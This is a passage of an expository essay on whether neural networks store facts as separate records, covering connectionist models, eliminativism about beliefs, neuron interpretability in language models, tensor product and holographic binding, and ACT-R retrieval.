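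One of the programme's demonstrations is McClelland's small network representing 27 members of two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each man has a unit, and this unit and the units for his name, gang, age group, education, marital status and occupation excite each other. Properties that exclude each other, such as "single" and "married", inhibit each other. If someone activates "Shark" and "in his 20s", the network settles on Ken, the only man who fits. If the network has no information about Lance's occupation, activating his unit partly activates the units for men who resemble him, and these fill in "burglar", which is correct. If someone activates only "Jet", the network activates "single", "in his 20s" and "junior high school education". Each of these is true of nine of the fifteen Jets, but no Jet has all three, and nobody stored a description of the typical Jet.

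McClelland and Rumelhart's model of reading seems to follow rules in a similar way. Its letter units excite the units for words that contain those letters, and the word units excite their letter units in return. Suppose the model is shown the non-word YEAD with the second letter smudged, so that it could be E or F. YEAR, BEAD, DEAD, HEAD and READ all become partly active and support E, while no similar word supports F. The model identifies the letter as E. It behaves as if it had a rule about which letters can go together in English, but it contains no such rule.

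Both networks, however, have a separate unit for each man or word, so neither is fully distributed. They show that a memory can recall from partial cues and generalize while keeping a discrete place for each item. They lack tolerance of damage, since removing Ken's unit would remove the record of Ken. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) applies a model with patterns spread over many units to both general and specific knowledge. With shared storage, nobody has to decide in advance which items get their own unit. But shared storage is only one way to get generalization, so the need to generalize does not by itself count against explicit records.

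### Symbols as approximations

Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) turned this outlook into a theory of how networks relate to symbols. A network represents a concept with many "subsymbols" instead of the single symbol a traditional model uses. Subsymbols are the activities of individual units, and they stand for finer features than the concepts people consciously use. Smolensky calls the level of symbols conceptual and the level of units subconceptual. One step at the conceptual level, such as fetching something from memory, can be a very large number of small numerical steps at the subconceptual level.

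The lower level has only soft constraints, not rules. Each constraint has a certain strength, and other constraints can outweigh it, whereas a hard rule either applies or doesn't. The network settles into a state that satisfies the constraints as well as possible. The result often matches what a rule would give, as with YEAD, and a psychologist can then describe the network as following that rule. But the network's behaviour will typically depart from the rule in some cases.

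These departures distinguish Smolensky's position from the option Fodor and Pylyshyn offered connectionists, which was to treat networks as hardware for a symbol system. If a network implements a symbol system, the symbolic theory is correct at its own level. For Smolensky, the symbolic theory is only approximately correct, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics, and predicting the exceptions requires the theory of the units.

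Smolensky also explains why explicit knowledge might seem more basic to the mind than it is. In science and law, people put knowledge into sentences so that many others can use it, check one another's conclusions and teach beginners. These benefits to society are not evidence that each person's brain also stores knowledge as sentences.

Smolensky's paper lists several doubts, the first being that it is "far from clear" whether connectionist models are powerful enough for high-level cognitive tasks. Smolensky later tried to supply some of what was missing with tensor products, a way of building activation patterns whose parts can be recovered.

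### A network trained on sixteen sentences

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built a network to show how knowledge can be stored without separate records. It has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, joined by 68 connections. Each connection has a weight, and each hidden or output unit has a bias, a fixed number added to its input. These 73 weights and biases hold all of the network's knowledge.

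The inputs are short sentences about animals. Eight digits stand for the animal and eight for what it is said to have, so "Dogs have fur" is

11000011 00001111.

Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Cats have paws" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". They used backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error in the output. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

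The network then correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in its training set. The reason is fairly easy to see from the training set, which gave the same answers for cats and dogs on fur, paws, fleas and fins, and also included the information that dogs have legs and do not have scales.

No part of the network holds the fact that dogs have fur. The seventh input unit is on only when the sentence is about dogs, so its four weights affect the output for all six sentences about dogs. The four weights leading to the output unit affect the output for all sixteen sentences.

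Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network in the same way on these sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". They report that the differences between the two networks were "many and widespread", and that none of them could be picked out as the new fact. This comparison does not isolate the effect of adding a fact, because the second network was trained separately. Training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences would probably also differ throughout. Shared weights are better evidence that the network does not store facts separately. Using backpropagation to teach the first network that fish have eggs would also change weights it uses for every other sentence about fish. One could avoid this by changing only the weights from two input digits that are on for "eggs" and off in all sixteen original sentences, but this depends on the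 particular code for "eggs", and "Dogs have fur" has no digits that are on for it alone.

Of the three requirements for declarative memory, the network lacks separability, and its general access is poor. It can classify a sentence presented to it, but it cannot retrieve what dogs have, and finding out which animals have fur would require testing every animal. Its inputs do have parts, because the same eight digits stand for dogs in every sentence, but the network was given that structure and did not have to store it.

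### From the network to beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues argue that ordinary talk about beliefs assumes propositional modularity, the idea that beliefs have content, can come and go one at a time, and can each affect a person's thinking or behavior on one occasion and not on another. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may know both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, either of which shows that the butler's story is false. When Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, we assume there is a fact about which belief led him to that conclusion, even if both did.

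A semantic network, an older model of memory, has a labelled node for each proposition, so a researcher can delete one proposition and leave the rest alone, or check which nodes were active during a search. Ramsey and colleagues say that for their own network it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur helped produce an answer, because every answer uses weights that carry many facts.

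Ramsey and colleagues add an argument about kinds, which Jerry Fodor suggested to them. Psychologists generalize about people who believe that dogs have fur. Endlessly many networks would correctly judge the sentence "Dogs have fur", but in their view these networks have nothing in common that a connectionist theory could describe. If so, believing that dogs have fur is not a category that a connectionist psychology would use.

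From this, Ramsey and colleagues infer that if human memory is like their network, there are no beliefs as ordinarily conceived. The view that some supposed thing does not exist is called eliminativism. Their model for it is caloric, the fluid that physicists thought was heat until a better theory led them to conclude that there was no such fluid. But a theory can also be badly wrong about things that do exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues admit that nobody has a general test for telling the two kinds of case apart, and that the decision depends on a judgement about how different the old and new theories are.

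The conclusion applies only if three conditions hold: the network's knowledge is widely distributed, its hidden units have no natural interpretation as symbols, and it is meant as a theory of the mind rather than of the mind's hardware. Ramsey and colleagues do not argue that human memory meets these conditions. They expect that readers who find it absurd to deny that beliefs exist will take the argument as a reason to reject such networks. Henry's case gives those readers some support, because he can learn where the keys are from one sentence, while a network like the one Ramsey and colleagues describe would need retraining.

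Other philosophers argue that the inference fails even if the conditions hold. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares beliefs to tables and chairs, which still exist even though quantum physics has no place for them. Bogdan (2015) argues that ordinary psychology is a social practice of sharing information about one another, with no commitment to how the mind is built. These replies may well succeed in defending the existence of beliefs, but they do so by requiring less of what is in the head, not by showing that a distributed memory stores its facts separately.

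### Patterns and dispositions

Some critics tried to find separate facts inside the network. When the input is "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each sentence has its own point, so perhaps that point is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people keep their beliefs while they are not using them. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without having thought about it today. But the network has only one activation state at a time, so the pattern for "Dogs have fur" exists only while that sentence is the input.

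A better candidate is the network's disposition to produce that pattern when it gets the sentence. Dispositions last even when nothing triggers them, as sugar is soluble while still in the bowl, and a network can have a great many at once. But Ramsey and colleagues object that these dispositions cannot be active or idle independently of one another. If Clouseau's brain worked like this, it would have one disposition to respond to the sentence about the hotel and another for the sentence about the train, but we would have no obvious way to say that only the first contributed to his conclusion about the butler.

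Neither proposal restores separability. The activation patterns are distinct, but the network does not store them, and the dispositions it does store all depend on the same 73 numbers. One could retrain the network to reject "Dogs have fur" and keep its other answers by continuing to train it on the other fifteen sentences, but the separate records would then be in the training set rather than in the network.

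A further objection, harder to dismiss, is that networks may store facts separately in a code that nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter a text over many memory addresses, so that nobody who looked at the memory could say where a given sentence was. Each sentence is still stored separately, and someone who understood the system could erase just one. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding such a code in networks would seriously undermine their argument, though they think it is up to their critics to find it.

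### Looking for a code in large networks

Researchers can now look for such a code in language models, which are far larger than the animal network. These models are built on transformers, networks that carry a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Many of a transformer's hidden units, usually called neurons, are in blocks known as MLPs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each of these neurons as adding its own fixed vector, multiplied by its current activation, to the residual stream.

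For some years, the evidence seemed to favour the distributed position. Anthropic (2023) reported that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network Inception v1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

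In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata examined what neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B respond to, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. In an experiment on Inception v1, design changes meant to help deep layers learn raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%, with the network's size and training data unchanged.

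The 90% figure is rough, as Cammarata says, because it depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation one considers. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge might count several. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

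Some of Cammarata's colleagues have tested the idea in ways that depend less on subjective judgments about what belongs together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in a related model, then checked whether the description predicted the neuron's behaviour. Using only the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though telling such passages from random text is fairly easy. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. They also found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

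In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. They interpreted each neuron's vector with the J-lens, a tool for translating a model's internal states into words, and tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and its contribution meant roughly the same thing in most layers.

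### Why a readable neuron is not a stored fact

Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's function is clear, but "John" alone cannot be true or false. To hold the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel, the model must connect the name to the book and to the relation of writing, which this neuron does not do. Switching it off would remove support from two unrelated facts.

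The same would be true in the animal network. If one of its hidden units were on for dogs and cats and off for fish, we could label it "mammal". The unit would help produce the network's answers about fur, paws and legs, but it would not be the belief that dogs have fur.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, and the model reached the answer by several paths. So a researcher may be able to read how a model recalls a fact without finding one place where the fact is kept. A single neuron could still, in principle, come close to being a record. If it fired only when the model was asked who wrote the fourth Gospel, and then promoted the answer "John", deleting it might delete just that fact.

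Large models also use very many neurons at a time, even when those neurons are a small share of the total. Tigges and colleagues found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero, in the parts of the model they tested, raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000.

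Whether a language model's memory is distributed depends on whether the stored items are taken to be concepts or facts. It now looks doubtful that each unit serves many concepts, since most of the neurons researchers have examined have one main function. Each fact still seems to be stored across many units, which it shares with other facts.

This weakens one of the three conditions in Ramsey and colleagues' argument, that hidden units have no natural interpretation. It also means that some of the questions they called senseless can be answered. In a model with a readable neuron for hotels and another for trains, a researcher could switch off each in turn and see whether the model still concluded that the butler was lying. That would show which of these concepts the conclusion depended on. It would not show that the model had used the belief that the hotel was closed, because the hotel neuron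 would also be active for the belief that it was open.

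## The structured-vector position: binding parts to roles in one pattern

The sentences that Ramsey and colleagues gave their animal network had parts, but the training did nothing to keep those parts recoverable inside the network. Other connectionists have designed patterns of activation from which the parts can be recovered. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) sets out a general method for this, which he began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

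Smolensky expected a network that merely implemented a symbol system to be faster and more tolerant of hardware faults, but just as brittle. He wanted patterns that could be described as symbol structures but that a network could still process with soft constraints.

### Tensor products

The method treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler, and assigns a vector to every role and every filler. To bind a filler f to a role r, one takes their outer product f rᵀ, as in the matrix memory of the first section. The pattern for the whole structure is the sum

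f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + f₃r₃ᵀ + …

Smolensky calls this a tensor product representation, because the tensor product extends the outer product to three or more vectors. A network has one "binding unit" for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit, and its activation is the product of those two units' activations.

Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1). The verb would need its own role, but this example omits it because it is always "loves". For "John loves Mary", the outer product of John and agent has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and that of Mary and patient has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum is the identity matrix. "Mary loves John" gives the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding the vectors for John and Mary without binding them to roles would give (1, 1) for both sentences.

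Multiplying the matrix by the agent vector, a step called unbinding, shows who does the loving. The result is (1, 0), which is John, for the first matrix and (0, 1), which is Mary, for the second.

In the earlier example, two different lists of facts could have produced the identity matrix. Here the roles act as cues and are fixed and known, so only one set of fillers fits the matrix, and unbinding finds it even without a list of possible fillers. The reader still needs to know the two role vectors, but that is far less than a copy of the facts, since the same two vectors are used for every sentence of this form.

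Smolensky points out that the numbers in the binding units are exactly the weights of a simple matrix memory that takes roles as cues and returns fillers. A matrix memory stores these numbers in its connections, but a tensor product representation holds them as activations, so the network can pass them on and process them as a single object.

### When unbinding is exact

Multiplying by the role vector itself gives the exact filler only if the roles are at right angles. Suppose agent is still (1, 0) but patient is (0.6, 0.8). The pattern for "John loves Mary" then has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), like the memory M of the first section, so unbinding the agent returns John plus 0.6 times Mary. Smolensky calls this error intrusion.

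Multiplying the matrix by a different vector removes the error. The vector must have a dot product of 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role, as (1, −0.75) does here. Multiplying by it gives (1, 0), which is exactly John. The corresponding vector for the patient, (0, 1.25), returns exactly Mary.

Such unbinding vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many dimensions as roles. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) rely on the same condition when they ask whether trained networks form such patterns on their own. McCoy and colleagues add that unbinding can be quite accurate even when this condition isn't met.

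Smolensky also worked out what happens when there are more roles than dimensions, using strings of any length with a random vector of length 1 for each position. As more positions are filled, the intrusions add up. According to his formula, their expected total size equals that of the correct filler at about 13 bindings for roles of 100 dimensions and about 40 for roles of 1,000. These figures are pessimistic because he added up the sizes of the intrusions as if none of them cancelled. An extra item in the tensor product makes all the others slightly less clear, whereas a network with 13 separate slots could not hold a fourteenth item at all.

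### Operations on whole structures

Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition was that processes must respond to structure. Tensor products allow some processes of this kind. Multiplying any pattern for "X loves Y" on the right by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) exchanges its two columns, which gives the pattern for "Y loves X". The same matrix works whoever X and Y are, just as the tape machine's rule for P&Q applied to any P and Q. It also works for a person who has never filled the agent role before.

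Smolensky proves similar results for lists and trees. One linear operation on the pattern can remove the first item of a list or extract the left or right branch of a tree. A single unbinding can also find where in a tree a given word occurs, whereas a conventional program would follow the branches one by one. The parts of a structure therefore affect what the network does, although no unit stands for John alone. Researchers also dispute whether this is enough to make the parts real constituents.

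### The cost of nesting

In "Bill knows that John loves Mary", the sentence "John loves Mary" fills a role. Its pattern is already a matrix, and binding it to the role multiplies every number in the matrix by every number in the role vector. If fillers and roles have 10 dimensions, a simple sentence takes 100 numbers, a sentence containing another takes 1,000, and one more level takes 10,000. Counting a simple sentence as depth 1, a structure of depth k built from d-dimensional vectors takes d^(k+1) numbers.

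The growth is prohibitive for vectors of realistic size. Pence, Yamada and Singh calculate in *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) that storing parse trees as a product of five vectors with 128 dimensions each would take about 30 billion numbers. Smolensky recognized the problem and left its solution to later work. Nesting also produces patterns of different sizes at different depths, so a network cannot directly add or compare them.

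### Holographic reduced representations

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, kept the size fixed by compressing the outer product. His binding operation, circular convolution, adds up the products in groups, so that two vectors of n numbers give another vector of n numbers. For vectors c and x with three numbers each, the result t is

t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂

t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂

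t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂.

These three sums contain the nine products of the outer product. To unbind, one convolves t with an approximate inverse of the role, which keeps the role's first number in place and reverses the order of the rest.

Let John be (1, 0, 0), Mary (0, 1, 0), agent (0.8, 0.6, 0) and patient (0.6, −0.8, 0). With these values, binding John to a role leaves the role vector unchanged, and binding Mary to it moves each number one place to the right, with the last number going to the front. "John loves Mary" is therefore

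(0.8, 0.6, 0) + (0, 0.6, −0.8) = (0.8, 1.2, −0.8).

The approximate inverse of agent is (0.8, 0, 0.6), and convolving the sentence with it gives (1.36, 0.48, −0.16). The dot product of this result with John is 1.36 and with Mary only 0.48, so John is the better match, though the result is not exactly John's vector. Unbinding the patient gives (−0.48, 1.36, −1.12), which matches Mary better than John.

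With such short vectors, however, the method fails on "Mary loves John". That sentence is encoded as (0.6, 0, 0.6), and unbinding its agent gives (0.48, 0.36, 0.84), which is slightly closer to John than to Mary. Plate uses much longer vectors, whose n elements are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The noise shrinks as n grows, and in practice n is in the hundreds or thousands.

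Most random vectors also have an exact inverse, but using it usually gives a noisier result. It tends to be longer than the approximate inverse, so it amplifies the noise from the other bindings in the sum. Unitary vectors avoid this problem because their approximate inverse is exact. *Hyper-Dimensional Fingerprints as Molecular Representations* (2026) uses them to encode molecules, because ordinary random vectors would concentrate the information in a few frequencies after repeated binding.

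Plate tested the method on six sentences with vectors of 512 numbers. He built each person's vector from a part for "being", a part for "person" and a random part for that individual. When he unbound the agent of "Mark ate the fish", the best match was Mark, with a score of 0.62. John scored 0.47 and Paul 0.41, mainly because their vectors share the "being" and "person" parts with Mark's. "John ate" has no object, and unbinding that role gave no score above 0.07, so the method can also show that a role is empty. Plate calculated that, using randomly chosen vectors of this size, the method would identify Mark correctly at least 99.6% of the time with three other people in the vocabulary, and at least 98.4% with 100.

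A sentence's vector is the same length as a word's, so it can fill a role in another sentence. Plate encoded "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" in 512 numbers and tried two ways of finding who ate. Unbinding both roles together gave Mark a score of 0.27, only slightly above Paul's 0.23. For the second, he unbound the inner sentence, replaced the noisy result with the exact vector for "Mark ate the fish", and then unbound the agent, which gave the clearer scores above.

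Another drawback of convolution is that it ignores the order of the vectors, so it binds the agent of an object in the same way as the object of an agent. Using separate roles for each verb, such as "agent of eating", removes most of the confusion, but confusion can still arise when a verb occurs inside both the subject and the object of the same verb. Variants that scramble the vectors before combining them are sensitive to order.

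### The clean-up memory

To convert the result (1.36, 0.48, −0.16) into "John", the system needs a second memory, called a clean-up memory, which holds the exact vectors and returns the closest one. Plate says it must store every item the system can produce. In his simulations, it was an array of vectors, and the program computed the dot product of the noisy result with each of them.

Such an array is itself a small symbolic memory, so the method might seem to recall structured facts only because it has a conventional store attached.

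But for simple sentences the array holds only a vocabulary. With 1,000 names there are a million sentences of the form "X loves Y", and none of them needs its own entry. The array contains John and Mary, while the sentence vector encodes who loves whom. A Classical system also needs a stock of basic symbols, so having one doesn't mean that the sentences are stored as separate records.

For nested sentences, however, Plate needed an entry for the whole embedded sentence "Mark ate the fish" to get the clearer answer about who ate the fish. A system that relies on this technique stores each embedded fact, so the list grows with what the system knows. The system can work without the extra entries, but noise then builds up with each level of nesting.

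A neural network could also serve as the clean-up memory. Plate thought Hopfield networks were poor candidates because of their low capacity, which would be fewer than 80 items for vectors of 512 numbers. Gritsenko and colleagues describe networks with few active units that can store more patterns than they have units, but these too may return a pattern that was never stored. They mention that a hash table of all the stored vectors could quickly check for this if biological realism does not matter, though that would bring back the explicit list.

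Searching the vocabulary can take up much of the running time. In *HyperSpace*, Snyder, Capodieci and colleagues (2026) timed two holographic systems on spatial tasks and found that comparing vectors and cleaning them up took most of the time. One system's operations needed less computation in theory, but the two systems took about equally long overall.

Pence and colleagues go further and call vocabulary search unavoidable even for tensor products, which seems too strong. If the roles are linearly independent and the pattern is undamaged, unbinding a tensor product returns the filler's exact vector, which another part of the network can use immediately. A search is needed when the result is noisy or when someone wants the filler's name.

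### Hyperdimensional computing and the wider family

Plate's system belongs to a family called vector symbolic architectures. Pentti Kanerva named the approach hyperdimensional computing, after its very long vectors. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020) note in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* that the angle between two random vectors of 10,000 numbers is almost certain to be within 5 degrees of a right angle. A designer can therefore pick a random vector for each new symbol.

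Schlegel and colleagues compare eleven versions, which differ in the numbers they use and in how they bind. In one of the simplest, every vector consists of 1s and −1s, and binding multiplies the vectors element by element. Multiplying by the same role a second time undoes the binding exactly, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1. When several bindings are added, undoing one still leaves noise from the others.

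An example that Schlegel and colleagues borrow from Kanerva is a record for the United States:

USA record = name × USA + currency × dollar + capital × Washington.

Multiplying the record by "currency" gives the vector for the dollar plus noise. "Monetary unit" would also work if its vector resembled the one for "currency". So the record has named fields, like a row in a database, but a user can query it with an approximate field name.

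One can query a record without knowing the field. Multiplying the record for the United States by "dollar" gives a noisy version of "currency", and multiplying a similar record for Mexico by that result gives a noisy version of "peso".

How many bindings fit into one vector depends mostly on its length. Plate found that the length n needed for k pairs is roughly

n = 4.5 (k + 0.7) ln(m / 30q⁴),

where m is the number of items in the vocabulary and q is the chance of making any error while recovering all the pairs. If q is one in a thousand and there are 1,000 items, three pairs need about 520 numbers and ten pairs about 1,500. Increasing the vocabulary to a million raises the requirement for ten pairs only to about 1,800. Each additional pair therefore costs far more than an additional word. Plate's formula is for random vectors, and similar items or repeated ones raise the chance of error.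 *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2023) derives formal limits for several designs, including sums of bindings that join more than two vectors.

The basic design has changed little. *Vector Field Transforms* (2026), for example, still adds up bindings of objects with positions, roles or times. Pence and colleagues propose a larger change to address the trade-off between size and noise. In their example of the problem, a vector of 128 numbers holds 1,000 bindings, and the signal is only about 0.36 times as strong as the noise. In their method, each filler consists of several short vectors. Binding removes from each vector whatever overlaps with the directions assigned to the roles, and takes the tensor product of what is left. The number of short vectors is fixed in advance, so nesting does not make the pattern grow.

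With two vectors of 128 numbers per filler, the memory has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. By their formula, the noise from 1,000 bindings is then about 0.25 against a signal of 1. An ordinary holographic vector of 16,384 numbers would perform about as well, but each item in its clean-up memory would also need 16,384 numbers, whereas here an item needs only 256. However, binding discards information, so it can't be reversed exactly. A user can test whether a particular filler is present, but finding out which one is there means trying the whole vocabulary, so the method depends on that vocabulary even more than Plate's does.

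### Keeping several facts apart

Within one fact, the parts of these patterns can largely be separated. Anyone who knows the roles can use them to list the fillers. To replace Mary with Sally in "John loves Mary", one unbinds the patient role to retrieve Mary, subtracts Mary's outer product with that role, and adds Sally's. Deleting a fact from a plain matrix memory required a separate record of both cue and answer, but here the role is enough because unbinding supplies the filler. In a holographic vector, one must clean up the retrieved filler before subtracting it, or some of it will remain.

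Separability fails between facts in the way Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Adding the matrices for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" gives a matrix with 1 in all four places, and so does adding those for "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary." The sum shows that both people love and both are loved, but not who loves whom. Smolensky makes this point with pairs of letters, where *ab* and *cd* together look the same as *ad* and *cb*.

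His remedy is to use more specific roles, so that *a* fills the role "followed by *b*" instead of "first". Another option is to bind each whole fact to its own label. Both methods keep the pairings but take up space. In a tensor product, ten-dimensional labels make the pattern ten times as large and keep at most ten facts exactly separate. In a holographic vector, all the labeled facts share the same limited capacity. Plate regards his vectors as suited to "small cohesive chunks" and recommends another kind of associative memory for long lists.

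That other memory must then keep many structured patterns apart, which is difficult if it is a linear matrix. Suppose it should return 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones. The patterns for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same sum as the patterns for "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary", so a linear memory's answers to the two pairs must also have the same sum. No amount of training can make it store the fact that John and Mary love each other but not themselves, because 1 + 1 would have to equal 0 + 0. Smolensky proves the general result and notes that a network may need extra hidden units that respond to combinations of bindings.

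Access is better than in a matrix memory that runs only forwards, because the same pattern can be used to answer both "who is the agent?" and "what is John's role?" In Plate's test, asking for John's role in "John saw the fish" gave the agent of seeing, with a score of 0.60. If John fills two roles, the answer is a blend of both. Patyk-Łońska, Czachor and Aerts describe a larger simulation by Plate, with several thousand vectors in the clean-up memory. Plate intended it as a counterexample to claims that role-filler patterns do not let one part of a relation be retrieved from the others.

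A partial cue can also find a whole sentence, because sentences with similar parts in similar roles have similar vectors. "John saw the fish" had a similarity score of 0.71 with "John saw Mark", but only 0.33 with "The fish saw John", which has the same words in different roles. Comparing the vectors requires no unbinding and no knowledge of the roles. Answering a question about one part of the sentence requires the right role vector, and putting the answer into words also requires a way to map the filler's vector to its name.

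## The hybrid position: symbolic records found by association

Plate's clean-up memory was a list of items that the system searched by similarity. It held mostly words, while the sentences stayed in the vectors. Supporters of the hybrid position would put facts on such a list too. Each fact would remain a discrete record that a program can display, correct or delete. A graded process, often a neural network, would find the right record from a partial or inexact cue.

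Pineda and colleagues mention two kinds of attempt to build symbolic associative memories, semantic networks and production systems, but conclude that practical ones are still lacking.

### Activation that spreads between records

Ross Quillian built an early semantic network in the 1960s by encoding dictionary definitions as nodes joined by labelled links. Each meaning of a word had one main node, and wherever another definition used the word, a secondary node pointed back to the main one. To compare two words, the program moved outward from both in turn and marked every node it reached. A node marked from both words was something they had in common. "Cry" and "comfort" met at "sad", because crying makes a sad sound and comforting makes someone less sad. The program connected "plant" to "live" by joining the definition of a plant, which gets food from the air, to the definition of food,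 which living things take in to stay alive. Nobody had entered that connection as a fact. The search found short paths first but otherwise treated all links alike.

ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition, attaches numbers to the records. It is a production system, meaning that it acts through if-then rules, and the rules draw on a store of facts called chunks. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) describes chunks as "record-like structures", of which the model can retrieve only one at a time. Which one it retrieves depends on activation. Anderson, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, gives the activation of a chunk as

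A = B + W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …

B is the base level, which is higher for facts that the model has used often or recently. Each S is the strength of association between the chunk and one element of the current situation, and each W is the attention that element gets. With the usual settings, the base level is

B = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …),

where the t's are the times in seconds since each use. If there are n elements, each gets attention 1/n. The strength of association is 2 − ln(fan), where the fan is the number of stored facts that involve the element.

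Suppose someone has learned that a hippie was in the park, and used this fact 100 seconds ago and again 25 seconds ago. The base level is ln(0.1 + 0.2) = −1.20. A question now mentions the hippie and the park. The person knows three facts about the hippie, so that association has strength 2 − ln 3 = 0.90. They know only one about the park, so that one has strength 2. The activation is

A = −1.20 + 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.25.

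ACT-R retrieves a chunk only if its activation A plus random noise is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0, the chance of retrieval is 1/(1 + e^(−A/0.4)), which is 65% here. Retrieval takes 0.35e^(−A) seconds, which is 0.27 seconds here. If the person knew only this one fact about the hippie, the activation would be 0.80, so the chance of retrieval would rise to 88% and the time would fall to 0.16 seconds.

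People show the same competition between facts that share a cue. In an experiment by Pirolli and Anderson, participants practised recognizing such sentences for ten days. Each person and place occurred in either one sentence or three, a count called the fan. Participants were slower when the fan was three, and practice reduced this difference but did not remove it. Anderson computed ACT-R's activations without fitting them to these data, and they predicted the recognition times with a correlation of 0.986.

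Fisher, Fegley and colleagues report in *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R* that the theory explains the effect well for fans of one to four, but that little is known about its predictions at realistic scales. With the formula's constant at 2, an element that occurs in eight or more facts has a negative strength, so hearing your sister's name would make everything you know about her harder to recall. A modeller can avoid this by raising the constant, but then has to choose it to suit the size of the memory.

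ACT-R is still a counterexample to the claim that symbolic records cannot be associative. It can retrieve a fact from part of that fact, and context and past use affect what it retrieves. It has more difficulty when a cue only resembles the stored content. If the question mentions a beatnik, that word adds no activation to the chunk about the hippie unless somebody has supplied an association between the two. Kelly and Reitter note in *Holographic Declarative Memory* that ACT-R lacks a robust way to learn such associations, and that modellers have to set them by hand.

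A holographic version of ACT-R replaces the original's store with vectors, one per value, and keeps no chunks. When a model adds a large red square, the vector for "red" gains the questions to which red is the answer, such as "what colour is the square?" The holographic version's results correlated with human recall of word lists at 0.90, against 0.87 for the original. For the fan effect, the correlation was 0.91, against 0.95 for the original. ACT-R's formula includes this effect explicitly, but in the holographic version it arises because several facts share one vector. The vector for "hippie" has to point towards every question about the hippie at once, so its match with each one falls from 1 to 0.71 with two facts and 0.58 with three. Both designs fit these experiments about equally well, so we cannot use them to determine whether human memory keeps separate records.

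### Networks that read and write a table

In 2014, Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the neural Turing machine, a neural network connected to an external table of numbers. They followed it in 2016 with the differentiable neural computer. In both, the network, called the controller, learns through training how to use the table. The table is the kind of separate, expandable store that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network could not have in its own connections.

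To read by content, the controller produces a cue, and the machine computes how similar the cue is to each row. It then turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, usually with softmax. Softmax multiplies each similarity by a sharpness setting, raises e to the result, and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all rows. The machine returns the weighted average of the rows.

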